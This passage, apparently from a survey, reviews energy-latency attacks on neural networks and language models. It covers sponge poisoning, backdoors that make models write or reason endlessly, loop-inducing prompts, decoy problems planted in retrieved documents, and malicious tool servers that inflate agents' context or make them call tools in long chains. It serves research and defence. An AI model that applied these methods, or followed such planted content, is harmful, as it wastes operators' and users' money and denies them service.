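Sponge poisoning requires the attacker to take part in training. *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) showed that editing a finished model can be enough. The method, called SpongeNet in an earlier version, changes only biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. Raising a bias just before a ReLU function makes some negative results positive, so ReLU no longer sets them to zero.

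The attacker runs a few images through the model and records the distribution of the outputs associated with each bias. The attacker starts in the first layer, with the bias whose outputs are most negative on average, and raises it by half a standard deviation at a time. If a step reduces energy use or pushes the total accuracy loss past a chosen limit, the attacker undoes it and moves on to the next bias. Most of the increase in energy use comes from the first few layers, which have the most activations.

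This attack needs at most 1% of the training data, and five pictures were enough for a 3.3% increase in one test. The effect is small, though. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 5 percentage points, the energy ratio rose by 1.4 to 7% in most classifiers and by up to 13% in autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild images. When te Lintelo and colleagues repeated sponge poisoning for comparison, it raised the ratio by up to 39%, but accuracy suffered more than in the original paper, with VGG-16 falling from 88% to 74% on road signs.

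### Tests on phones

Simulations can't settle whether poisoning makes real devices use more energy. te Lintelo and colleagues cite five zero-skipping chip designs from the earlier literature and say none has been built. But some phone chips do skip zeros, and *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of poisoned networks on two generations of phone. On the newer chip, a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a test run used 16% of the battery with a clean MobileNetV3 (a small image classifier) and 21% with the most heavily poisoned version. On the older Snapdragon 845, use rose from 16% to 18%, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

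The phone's current and voltage readings suggest a much smaller effect. After the warm-up, average power on the newer chip rose by 12%, from 6.3 to 7.1 watts, but the poisoned network finished 9% sooner. Multiplying power by time gives only 2% more energy. For a somewhat weaker poisoning, the battery gauge showed 20% of the charge used, yet the same calculation gives 4% less energy than for the clean network. With MobileNetV2, an older design, the battery use shown on the gauge rose from 16% to 20%, but average power did not rise at all. Readings that disagree this much are weak support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that modern phone chips are vulnerable. According to te Lintelo and colleagues, another phone test, by Paul and Kourtellis, found that networks took 13% longer on average and that batteries ran down 15% faster on cheap devices.

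### Language models that do not stop

Attackers can instead make a language model's output longer, which takes more computation on any hardware. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that seven models, when asked for extremely long outputs, either refused or wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens on average. They traced this to fine-tuning, the further training on example answers that turns a raw model into an assistant. A model rarely writes much more than the longest answer it saw during fine-tuning.

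A single long training example can remove a model's usual limit on output length. For less than a dollar, Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on nine ordinary examples and one that repeated a word up to the maximum output length. Afterwards, requests to repeat something produced the maximum of 16,384 tokens instead of 489, however many repetitions the user had asked for. Answers to ordinary questions kept their length and quality, so an owner who tested only those would find nothing wrong.

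The weakness appeared only on requests that resembled the poisoned example, and a single example of a long article or program did not produce it.

Someone who controls the whole fine-tuning process can tie endless output to a trigger. Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of the examples for four open models. Just deleting the stop token from those examples had almost no effect on three of the four. What worked best was an extra term in the loss for the poisoned examples:

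$$\mathcal{L}_{DoS} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(\text{stop}) + \mathcal{L}$$

Here $p_i(\text{stop})$ is the probability of the stop token at position $i$ of an answer with $K$ tokens, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the normal loss. The logarithm falls without bound as the probability approaches zero, so training pushes the stop token's probability down at every position. With the trigger, the models wrote 13,700 to 16,400 tokens on average, against 117 to 153 for models fine-tuned on clean data. This amplification of 102 to 131 times depends largely on the output limit, which the researchers set at 16,384 tokens. Without the trigger, the length and quality of answers hardly changed.

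Gao and colleagues also planted triggers in three kinds of agent. Depending on its task, a triggered agent ran a program with an endless loop, put its own session to sleep or kept clicking a purchase button that did nothing. The attack worked in 90 to 100% of the triggered tests. Two of the three kinds of agent needed a much larger share of poisoned examples, 20%.

### Triggers for longer reasoning

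An answer that never ends is easy to notice. Extra tokens are harder to notice in the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer, because users often don't read those steps.

*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes a tampered model for others to download and later sends triggered requests to services that use it. The trigger is a rare word, and repeating it more times makes the model reason for longer. Another language model made the training examples by taking correct solutions and adding one unnecessary round of checking for each repetition of the trigger. With two repetitions, reasoning became 2.9 to 5.8 times as long across five models and three sets of problems. For example, QwQ-32B's reasoning grew from 273 to 891 tokens on competition mathematics.

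Its accuracy on those problems also rose, from 50% to 78%. The original solutions used for training were mostly under 500 tokens, so the fine-tuned models probably reasoned too briefly to begin with and benefited from the "redundant" checks. Yi and colleagues note that ordinary reasoning models write thousands of tokens. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can increase and decrease the length of a model's reasoning, but not that the triggered model would be expensive to run by normal standards.

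Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) got a much larger effect with less access in *BadThink*. Their attacker changes 10 to 40% of the fine-tuning examples but does not control the training procedure. The trigger is an ordinary instruction in unusually stilted English. Each poisoned example has a long passage before the correct reasoning that contributes nothing to the solution. A helper model writes many versions of this passage, scores them for fluency and similarity to real reasoning, and uses the best as patterns for the next round. On competition mathematics, the trigger made reasoning more than 17 times as long, with little effect on accuracy.

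The victim would see a correct answer that took a long time. Liu and colleagues stress how natural the text looks, but the attack should be easier to detect in the training data than in the finished model. The method puts the same passage into every poisoned example, and the passage had to be at least 20,000 or 40,000 words long, depending on the experiment. Anyone who sorted the data by length or searched it for duplicates would probably find it.

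### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also tamper with a model after it has been loaded, by using hardware faults to flip bits of its parameters in memory. *BitHydra* (2025) describes a search for the bits in a language model's last layer that, when flipped, most reduce the probability of the stop token. The attacker must know the parameters and be able to cause faults at chosen places in the victim's memory, which is much harder than slipping examples into a data set.

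In tests with 100 everyday instructions, average output grew from about 200 tokens to between 1,870 and 2,010, and 90 to 98% of answers reached the length limit. The parameter changes need no trigger and affect every user of the machine, so an operator would soon notice the long answers. Reloading the parameters from a clean file should undo the changes, at least until the attacker repeats the attack.

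### Constant cost or a trigger

A model altered to use extra energy or time on every input wastes more as the victim's traffic grows, with no further work from the attacker. But the increase shows up in every measurement, and an owner with a clean model of the same design can find it by comparing the two. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that sponge poisoning raised the share of positive activations by 10 to 50% in every layer of one network, while their own bias edits changed it by only a few percent in some layers and not at all in others.

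Tests can miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. For the same reason, a developer could plant one in its own model as a brake. Each triggered request can also cost far more. If a trigger makes requests 17 times as expensive, using it in one of every 80 requests adds 20% to the total bill. But someone has to keep sending the trigger, and an operator who looks through the log of unusually long answers will see the same odd phrase repeatedly.

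### What cleaning a model costs

Cinà and colleagues tried to repair sponge-poisoned models by continuing their training with the sign of $\lambda$ reversed, which penalized non-zero activations. This often worked. VGG-16's energy ratio on celebrity faces fell from 0.98 to 0.56, below the clean model's 0.63, and its accuracy dropped by only one percentage point. On road signs, its energy ratio fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, and its accuracy dropped by three points.

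The repair ran for 100 passes through the data, as many as the original training, and shorter repairs left the model wasteful or less accurate. The journal version calls the cost "prohibitive" for most users, who outsource training because they can't afford to do it themselves. Cinà and colleagues recommend throwing the model away.

te Lintelo and colleagues tried cheaper remedies. Adding noise to the weights of the convolutional layers, a standard defence against backdoors, had practically no effect on either attack. Noise that only lowered the biases cut the extra energy from SkipSponge from 4.0% to 0.4% in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but sponge poisoning in the same network went only from 32.6% to 32.3%, because it changes parameters throughout the model.

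All these repairs require measuring the excess. The owner of a language model with an unknown trigger has no excess to measure, and may do better to replace the model with a copy from a trusted source.

### Who is exposed

An attacker has the most freedom when customers outsource training. Sponge poisoning threatens these customers only on hardware that skips calculations with zeros, but a dishonest trainer of language models doesn't need such hardware.

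In ordinary training runs, the attack worked when the attacker controlled 5% of the updates. Cinà and colleagues inferred from this that federated learning, in which many participants send updates to a common model, also looks vulnerable. But a federated server usually averages these updates, which may dilute the attack.

People who download models or fine-tuning data from public sites are probably the largest group at risk, because anyone can upload to those sites and accuracy tests don't reveal a backdoor. To exploit a backdoor, the attacker has to find a service that runs the tampered model and get the trigger into its input. A company that uses a commercial model directly from its developer mostly avoids these risks, unless it picks a version fine-tuned by a stranger.

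## Prompts that make language models write or reason for too long

An attacker can make a model write too much by controlling part of its input, without tampering with the model itself. In one experiment, three tokens were enough. All the methods have to keep the model from producing its stop token, but they do this in very different ways.

### Length as a stopping problem

Suppose that the stop probability $h$ is the same at every step and that the operator cuts every answer off at $M$ tokens. The answer gets a token number $k+1$ only if the model did not stop in the first $k$ steps, which has probability $(1-h)^k$. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected length:

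$$\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}(1-h)^k = \frac{1-(1-h)^M}{h}$$

With a cap of 8,192 tokens, if the chance $h$ of ending the answer at each token is 1 in 300, answers average 300 tokens. If $h$ falls to 1 in 20,000, the average rises to about 6,720 tokens, an amplification of 22, and two-thirds of answers reach the cap. Lowering $h$ to zero would raise the amplification only to 27. Once most answers reach the cap, differences between published amplification factors mainly reflect the caps the researchers chose and the length of their ordinary answers.

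In real models, $h$ is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and jumps when an answer is complete. An attack therefore has to keep the text from reaching a natural end.

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and then turns the scores into probabilities. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, split the stop probability into two parts:

$$\log h = \Delta - H$$

$\Delta$ is the stop token's score minus the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. Reducing the stop token's probability from 1 in 300 to 1 in 20,000 means lowering $\Delta - H$ by 4.2. An attacker can do this by lowering the stop token's score or by raising the entropy. Endless repetition has very low entropy, which on its own would make stopping more likely. But the repeated token's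 score is so far above the stop token's that $\Delta$ is negative enough to outweigh the low entropy.

### Suppressing the stop token

The most direct approach is to search for a prompt after which the stop token is improbable at every position. Engorgio, which Dong and colleagues published in 2024, does this with white-box access to the model. The attacker can't know in advance which words the model will write, so the method uses an adjustable probability distribution in place of the output. According to *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), Dong and colleagues reported outputs 2 to 13 times longer and found that the attack partly transferred between models.

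*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found Engorgio much less effective. On 12 open chat models, Engorgio prompts made answers only 1.1 to 2.0 times as long as ordinary ones, and at most 10% of the prompts counted as successful. Li and colleagues suspected the chat format was responsible. Chat software puts special markers between the user's text and the model's answer, and fine-tuning has taught the model to end its answers.

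They then repeated the test without the markers, so that two of the models just continued a text. Engorgio succeeded with 74% and 82% of prompts, but ordinary prompts had the same effect in 26% and 54% of cases, because a model that is continuing a text is less likely to stop. The average output was therefore only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as normal, under a cap of 1,024 tokens.

More generally, the prompt's influence on the next token tends to weaken as the output grows and puts more text between them. One unexpected word early on can also divert the output from the path the attacker optimised for.

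### Repetition loops

Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making the model repeat itself. Language models tend to copy patterns from their context, so each repetition makes the next one more likely, which keeps the output going. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, interpretability studies have found units in the middle layers that detect repeated text and units in higher layers that amplify the copying. Some researchers also regard repetition as a fallback when no continuation is clearly probable.

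Repetition in the user's text alone did not start a loop in chat models. Li and colleagues found that a few repetitions in the model's own output did. Their attack appends 30 tokens to an ordinary question and adjusts them, with white-box access, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{cycle} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{c}P_i(t_j)$$

where $t_1$ to $t_c$ are the tokens of the cycle, $N$ is the output length and $P_i(t_j)$ is the probability of token $t_j$ at position $i$. The formula rewards any token of the cycle at any position, because it is hard to predict where a loop will begin. The stop token doesn't appear in it at all.

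The table shows average output lengths for five of the 12 models. LLMEffiChecker, an older method, slightly changes the words in the question that most affect output length.

| Model | Cap | Ordinary | Engorgio | LLMEffiChecker | LoopLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 8,192 | 298 | 461 | 1,497 | 7,439 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 353 | 396 | 1,486 | 3,892 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,048 | 248 | 484 | 845 | 1,700 |
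| Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 270 | 361 | 711 | 836 |
| StableLM 3B | 1,024 | 222 | 353 | 619 | 712 |

LoopLLM made outputs 25 times as long on the first model and about 3 times as long on the last two, but most of that difference comes from the models' different output caps. The outputs ranged from 70% to 95% of the cap.

Li and colleagues ran each prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if more than an eighth of the runs reached the cap. This threshold is low, but for the first two models the averages are so close to the cap that most runs must have reached it or come close.

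Software usually picks each token with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The loops formed most reliably at moderate temperatures, and high temperatures broke them up. When the software always picked the most probable token, an ordinary word slightly more probable than the one that would begin the cycle could keep a loop from starting.

### Outputs that provably never end

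Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024), in *Non-Halting Queries*, worked out when a loop lasts forever. Suppose that a model can read at most $w$ tokens at once and that older text drops out as new text comes in. The temperature is zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. The output begins with $b$ other tokens and then repeats a cycle of $c$ tokens. Hammouri and colleagues prove that it will never end if, and only if, the cycle is still intact after

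$$w + b + c$$

tokens. By token $b + w$, the model's window contains nothing but the cycle. The next token depends only on what is in the window, and $c$ tokens later the window holds exactly the same text again. The same input has to give the same output, so the cycle repeats without end.

The proof needs all of these conditions. A service that ends an answer at a fixed length, or when the context window is full, does not meet them all. If the choice of tokens is at all random, the output will eventually end even if the probability of stopping at each step is tiny.

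In practice, though, a loop can persist even when tokens are chosen at random. Many services sample only from the most probable tokens that together reach, say, 95%. If the repeated token alone has a probability above 95%, it is the only one left and $h$ is exactly zero. In one experiment at temperature 1, a loop started in about 4 of 10 runs. The researchers let the output run past 250,000 tokens, about 30 times the model's context window, and the loop never broke.

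Hammouri and colleagues got chat models into such loops with a single prompt template built around a repeated word. They tried it with 100 random words at temperature zero, increasing the number of repetitions up to 1,000. The attack worked for 97 words on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 91 on Gemma 2 9B, 44 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It took an average of 5 or 6 repetitions on the first two models and 685 on Gemini. Changing a few words or spaces in the template could break the attack.

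The term "non-halting" overstates the commercial results, because OpenAI's service cut GPT-4o off at 4,096 tokens and the theorem requires a loop longer than the model's 128,000-token window. In the tests, the outputs were in a stable loop when they reached the cap, with the probability of the repeated tokens close to 1.

Hammouri and colleagues also searched for three-token inputs that would make a model write some token twice, this time with white-box access to Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 10,000 they found, 1,512 led to an endless loop. Such inputs are mostly gibberish, which training hardly covers.

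They had first noticed the problem by accident in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. In a later test of 20 such systems built on Enron emails, about 0.1% of nonsense questions led to endless output. The retrieved passages in those cases contained repeated text, such as email headers. The test's instructions were much like those in the attack template, so the rate for ordinary users is probably lower.

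### Asking for a very long answer

The simplest method is to ask for a huge amount of text. Feiglin and colleagues tested nine kinds of plain-language request on nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a cap of 5,000 tokens. Some asked for an enormous number of items, and others for every member of a vast category, a complete old book or an endless story. For each kind, they ran 100 requests four times and compared the results with those from ordinary chat questions.

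All nine models wrote more than they did for the ordinary questions. They hit the cap most often when a request named a target length or asked for text that takes many tokens for its size, such as numbers written out in words. Role play and changes of format had weaker effects. Most models gave answers of similar length when the researchers repeated a request, but Gemini and the two Llama models sometimes switched between short and very long answers.

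Refusals did not always prevent long outputs. Models refused between 10% (GPT-5) and 82% (the small Qwen3 4B) of explicit length requests, but several declined and then wrote thousands of tokens, sometimes after announcing a short version. Models refused 45 to 93% of requests for every member of a category, but these refusals were usually only a few words long.

Such requests can be legitimate. A customer who wants 1,000 quiz questions and pays for the tokens has received a service, and the request uses no more computation than a comparable task would. *BenchOverflow* is stronger evidence that these models rarely limit their own output than that their operators lose money. Still, an attacker could send such requests to a free service without optimising the prompt, having access to the model's internals or using strange-looking text.

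### Searching with queries alone

A black-box attacker can also search for short inputs that have nothing to do with length on the surface. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, compared two ways of doing this. The first, EOGen, is an evolutionary search like the one Shumailov and colleagues used for sponge examples, but restricted to strings of 3 to 7 English-looking tokens. It scores each string by

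$$R = L - 2\ell - 5\,(B - i)$$

where $L$ is the output length, $\ell$ the length of the prompt, $B$ the cap and $i$ the position of the stop token. The last term disappears if the model never stops. The second method, RL-GOAL, trains a small network by reinforcement learning to write prompts that produce an output of a chosen length.

EOGen worked well on only one of three models. On Phi-3 mini, the average output was 1.39 times the model's 4,096-token window, against 0.51 times for random words. The figures were 0.47 and 0.42 on Llama 2 7B, and 0.49 and 0.50 on DeepSeek-Coder 7B. Manu and colleagues' DeepSeek-Coder results contradict their claim that EOGen beats all the baselines on every model.

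RL-GOAL did better. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, it raised Llama 2 7B's average output from 1,477 to 8,342 tokens and the average time from 40 to 289 seconds. It was trained on that model, but it also raised Phi-3 mini's average output from 2,687 to 11,061 tokens, and 46% of those outputs reached the cap. Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in this test with "chat" in its name, had the shortest outputs both with and without the attack. Its average rose from 369 to 2,055 tokens, and it never reached the cap.

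These tests used text completion, where Engorgio had also looked far more effective than in chat. The two 7B models used with EOGen are base models, which are not trained as assistants and often write for too long even without an attack.

### Decoy problems for reasoning models

BadReasoner and BadThink used backdoors to lengthen a model's reasoning, which many services hide from the user. OverThink, which Kumar, Roh and colleagues presented in 2025, lengthens the reasoning without a backdoor, using only a document that the model reads.

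The attacker plants a decoy problem in text that the victim's system will later retrieve, such as a web page. The model works on the decoy as well as the user's question, but its answer can look normal. The user or the operator pays for the extra tokens, though neither has done anything unusual. Feiglin and colleagues cite slowdowns of 18 times on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, and 46 times on SQuAD, whose questions are answered in an accompanying passage.

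Miao and colleagues later ran four versions of OverThink on mathematics problems. The table compares the most effective version in each case with Chatter Attack, their own white-box method. It gives the average number of output tokens, with the amplification in brackets. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and MathQA contains multiple-choice problems. The cap was 16,384 tokens.

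| Model | Problems | Ordinary | OverThink, best version | Chatter Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | GSM8K | 424 | 851 (2.0) | 13,346 (31.5) |
| | MATH-500 | 1,271 | 1,904 (1.5) | 9,578 (7.5) |
| | MathQA | 411 | 789 (1.9) | 7,429 (18.1) |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 991 | 2,314 (2.3) | 3,298 (3.3) |
| | MATH-500 | 3,007 | 4,267 (1.4) | 5,303 (1.8) |
| | MathQA | 3,956 | 3,886 (1.0) | 6,915 (1.7) |
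| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 253 | 859 (3.4) | 1,980 (7.8) |
| | MATH-500 | 390 | 1,259 (3.2) | 1,893 (4.9) |
| | MathQA | 113 | 785 (7.0) | 911 (8.1) |

OverThink's factors here are far below 18 and 46, probably partly because a decoy adds to the reasoning instead of multiplying it. If the question takes $B$ tokens of reasoning and the decoy takes $D$, the amplification is $(B+D)/B$. A 5,000-token decoy therefore increases the reasoning 26 times for a 200-token question, but only 2.25 times for a 4,000-token question. Competition problems need much more reasoning than factual questions. The models were also different, and a mathematical decoy may be less well hidden among mathematics problems than in a web page.

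The simplest version, with a decoy unrelated to the question, made outputs shorter in seven of the nine cases. When a decoy did lengthen the output, the answer could still be correct. QwQ-32B's outputs on GSM8K became 2.3 times as long, and its accuracy stayed above 99%.

For comparison, Miao and colleagues also tested a plain instruction to be exhaustive. On GSM8K, it made the three models write 2.1, 2.7 and 4.2 times their normal output, slightly more in each case than the best version of OverThink. Decoys therefore add little for an attacker who can type into the service, but they are useful when the attacker can reach the model only through a document.

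### Making the first words expressions of doubt

Chatter Attack puts 20 optimised tokens in front of the question. Its main aim is modest: the model should begin its reasoning with a short phrase that usually comes before more reasoning, such as a remark that the problem needs a twist. A short target is much easier to optimise for than thousands of tokens without a stop. The attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ID} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{IA} + \mathcal{L}_{GE}$$

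$\mathcal{L}_{ID}$ is small when the opening phrase is probable. $\mathcal{L}_{IA}$ is small when the model pays a lot of attention to that phrase after words like "wait" and "alternatively". Miao and colleagues included this term because the model paid little attention to the phrase in failed attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{GE}$ is small when the entropy is high, which lowers $h$ according to the equation above.

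The opening phrase accounts for most of the extra length. With the 7B model on GSM8K, optimising for it alone produced 8,088 tokens, 19 times the normal length. Adding the other two terms raised this to 13,346.

A bound in the paper connects the method to the stopping formula. If the model writes the phrase, which has $m$ tokens, with probability $p$, and the stop probability never exceeds $q$ afterwards, the expected length is at least

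$$p\left(m + \frac{1-(1-q)^{M-m}}{q}\right)$$

This part follows from simple probability. The link to the attack is weaker because Miao and colleagues assume that more attention to the phrase lowers the stop token's score, and their evidence for this is a correlation.

The attack is easy to notice in the results. On MATH-500, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mostly because the model hit the cap before giving an answer. In the example that Miao and colleagues print, the model spends 16,384 tokens trying to work out what the gibberish in front of the question means, rather than doubting its solution.

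They also describe a black-box version, which fits a statistical model to the scores of earlier attempts and uses it to choose the next one. It reached 18.5 times the normal length on the same model and problems, but the scores depend on token probabilities, which not every service returns.

### Overthinking and drift

Zhang and colleagues sort these attacks by their effect on the output. In *overthinking*, the text stays relevant to the task and the model can still stop normally, but it writes much more than the task needs. In *unbounded drift*, the output loses its connection to the task or no longer moves towards an end, as in a repetition loop. Length alone doesn't determine the category. When an output begins as overthinking and turns into drift, they classify it by whatever mainly keeps the model generating.

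In the stopping problem, overthinking delays the rise in $h$, while drift prevents it. Drifting outputs therefore tend to reach the cap, whatever it is. Overthinking usually ends on its own, so raising the cap may make little difference.

Zhang and colleagues classify OverThink, BadReasoner and BadThink as overthinking, and LoopLLM, Engorgio and the non-halting queries as drift. They also cite work on reasoning models that keep repeating the same reflections, which shows that drift isn't limited to repeated words.

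The two criteria can conflict. Reasoning about a planted decoy is unrelated to the user's task, but the model stops normally when it finishes. Chatter Attack is also hard to classify. Its outputs keep changing their wording and look like reasoning, but the printed example no longer addresses the original problem and runs to the cap, so the attack fits drift better. The same attack on a stronger model may be closer to overthinking.

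### Images and video

Attackers can search for harmful inputs more easily when a model accepts images, because pixels, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. Verbose Images, a 2024 method, alters pixels to delay the stop token, and made descriptions 7.9 to 8.6 times as long, according to Feiglin and colleagues. LingoLoop, from 2025, uses information about which parts of speech tend to come before a stop, and also pushes the model into loops. It made Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, generate up to 30 times the normal number of tokens.

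*VidDoS* (2026) uses a single trigger that works on many videos. On Qwen3-VL and a set of driving videos, it made answers more than 240 times as long, even at a temperature of 1.5. Answers were capped at 512 tokens, so the ordinary ones can't have been longer than about two tokens. Reading a video takes a lot of computation before the first word is written, so the total computation must have risen far less than 240 times. The delay could still matter in a car that waits for the answer.

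### Commercial and newer models

Most of the large factors come from small open models. LoopLLM tested 12 models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, Manu and colleagues tested none above 13 billion, and Chatter Attack reached its factor of 31.5 on a 7B model. To attack most commercial models, attackers have to either prepare a prompt on another model and hope that it transfers, or search for one by querying the target, as ThinkTrap does.

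Prompts that cause repetition loops partly transferred to other models. Li and colleagues optimised prompts on two Llama 3 models at once, since prompts that work on both are more likely to work on a third. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the average output rose from 341 to 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 (2.7 times) and from 437 to 894 on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.0 times). On these models, 43% and 37% of the prompts, respectively, met the low threshold for success.

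Transfer was weaker for Chatter Attack. Prefixes from gpt-oss-20b made the outputs of OpenAI's o3 1.9 to 2.7 times as long. Prefixes from the distilled 7B model made the outputs of the full DeepSeek-R1 only 1.2 times as long on GSM8K, a difference within the margin of error, and 1.4 times as long on MathQA. The models in each pair are closely related, which should have helped the attack transfer.

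The best evidence on a large current model comes from a black-box search run directly against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Miao and colleagues report these average token counts:

| Tasks | Ordinary | Attacked | Amplification | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 | 2,620 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 | 9,336 |
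| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 | 7,310 |
| Office and professional work (GDPval) | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 | 3,815 |

So larger-scale training had not removed the weakness. Hammouri and colleagues thought newer models resist loops better, but their results are mixed. One word that sent earlier versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro into a loop did not work on the August 2024 version. But GPT-4o needed fewer repetitions to start looping than the older GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed fewer than its predecessors.

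A clearer change is that ordinary answers have become longer. In the tests by Feiglin and colleagues, GPT-5 used 1,933 tokens on an average chat question and Claude Sonnet used 310. The tests capped output at 5,000 tokens, so an attack could have amplified GPT-5's average by at most 2.6 times and Claude Sonnet's by up to 16 times. Reasoning models can therefore look safer when compared by amplification factor, even though they cost more to attack and to run. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the terminal tasks had the smallest amplification of the four but the most wasted tokens.

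## Agents: repeated calls, growing context and loops

An agent can use a lot of computation while generating very little text. It calls its model many times for one task, and each call includes the record of the task so far: the instructions, the model's earlier steps and whatever the tools returned. The agent's software has to resend this record because the model keeps no memory between calls.

### How the context adds up

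Suppose an agent's first call has 5,000 tokens of input and every later call has 500 more than the one before. The twentieth call then has 14,500 tokens of input, and the 20 calls together have 195,000. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the general formula. If the first call has $P$ tokens and each step adds $T$, the total input of $N$ calls is

$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

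The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. With 200 calls instead of 20, the total would be 10.95 million tokens, or 56 times as much.

Now suppose a tool returns 30,000 tokens after call 3, perhaps a long web page or a log file, and the agent keeps them in its context. Each of the remaining 17 calls includes them, which adds 510,000 tokens and makes the total 3.6 times as large. If the tool had returned them after call 19, they would have added only 30,000 tokens.

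The growth slows or stops once the context window is full. In an ordinary chat, old text then drops out and the computation per turn levels off, as *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) explains. Agents often need old tool results for longer than a chat needs old messages. Their software can replace old results with a summary, but writing it takes tokens, and the summary may leave out something important. Re-reading uses many tokens even without an attacker. In *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026), an agent running a series of experiments used 1.25 million tokens on one task when it re-read its history, and 627,000 when it kept its state between steps.

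If a call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, caching lets the server reuse the keys and values it has already computed for that text, and providers usually charge less for those tokens. The table shows the 20-call example with an assumed discount of 90%, excluding any fee for storing the cache.

| | Without the large tool result | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 14,500 | 44,500 | 3.1 |
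| Repeated input tokens | 180,500 | 660,500 | 3.7 |
| Cost at full price, in tokens | 195,000 | 705,000 | 3.6 |
| Cost with the discount, in full-price tokens | 32,550 | 110,550 | 3.4 |

The discount cuts the bill by more than 80%, but the large result still makes the task 3.4 times as expensive. The cached tokens also continue to take up server memory.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes three ways of exploiting agents: content that persists in the context, oversized tool outputs, and errors that cause endless retries. The 30,000-token result combines the first two because it is large and stays in the context, so the agent processes it 17 times.

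### Tool results that stay in the context

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets anyone offer a tool server. *Persistent Billable State* examines what a malicious or hacked server can do once an agent is allowed to use it. The server returns plausible material with padding and suggests another step, so the agent calls again with the padding still in its context. The attacker needs no access to the user's machine or account.

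Zhang and colleagues tried six versions of this attack. The simplest returned similar amounts of padding every time. Others varied the format, sent the agent from one tool to the next, or asked for long analyses to make the model write more. One started with small results and made them larger later, and another adjusted the size of its results according to whether the agent kept going.

In 243 runs on six families of models, the highest total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Some of this increase is normal, because any agent that makes several calls reads more than its first input. For the harmless 20-call agent above, the ratio would be 39. The test sessions also began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, so the first input was probably short, which would raise the ratio.

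At list prices, 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. Nine ordinary sessions cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most. The attacked sessions cost nearly 60 times as much on average, though nine sessions are a small baseline.

Total input depended heavily on how long the agent kept running. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs with the simplest version ended within two turns, and total input averaged 23 times that of the first call. With the version that started small, it reached 386 times.

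Deleting old tool results would stop the accumulation, but agents often need them. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents on each of two services solved only 2 when the software deleted those results. When it replaced them with short summaries, the agents solved 10 on one service and 11 on the other. On other tasks, where tool results repeated known facts and added filler, keeping all the results cost 21 to 36% more than deleting or summarising them, after accounting for the lower price of cached input.

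### Long chains of tool calls

A tool server can also make the model itself generate long outputs. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the text that a server shows to the agent, such as descriptions and status messages. They added instructions to go through several numbered stages and send a long list at each one. If the agent abbreviates the list, the server returns an error and requests it again. After the last stage, the server returns the same result as an unmodified server would.

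The attacker looks for the wording $\theta$ that gives

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(\tau(q;\theta))\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \Pr[\text{success}] \ge p_{min}$$

where $q$ is a user's request, $\tau$ is the resulting chain of calls and $C$ is the number of tokens the model writes. The condition on success matters because a user whose task fails is more likely to investigate. To find the wording, Zhou and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries small edits, runs the agent a few times with each and continues from the most promising ones. A handwritten version without this search already produced very long chains, but on Qwen3 32B it worked in only 51% of cases on one test set, against 81% after the search.

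The table shows the results on that test set, ToolBench. The last column counts only attacked runs that were both long and successful.

| Model | Tokens written, ordinary | Tokens written, attacked | Amplification | Tasks solved, ordinary → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98% → 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 95% → 81% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 95% → 83% |
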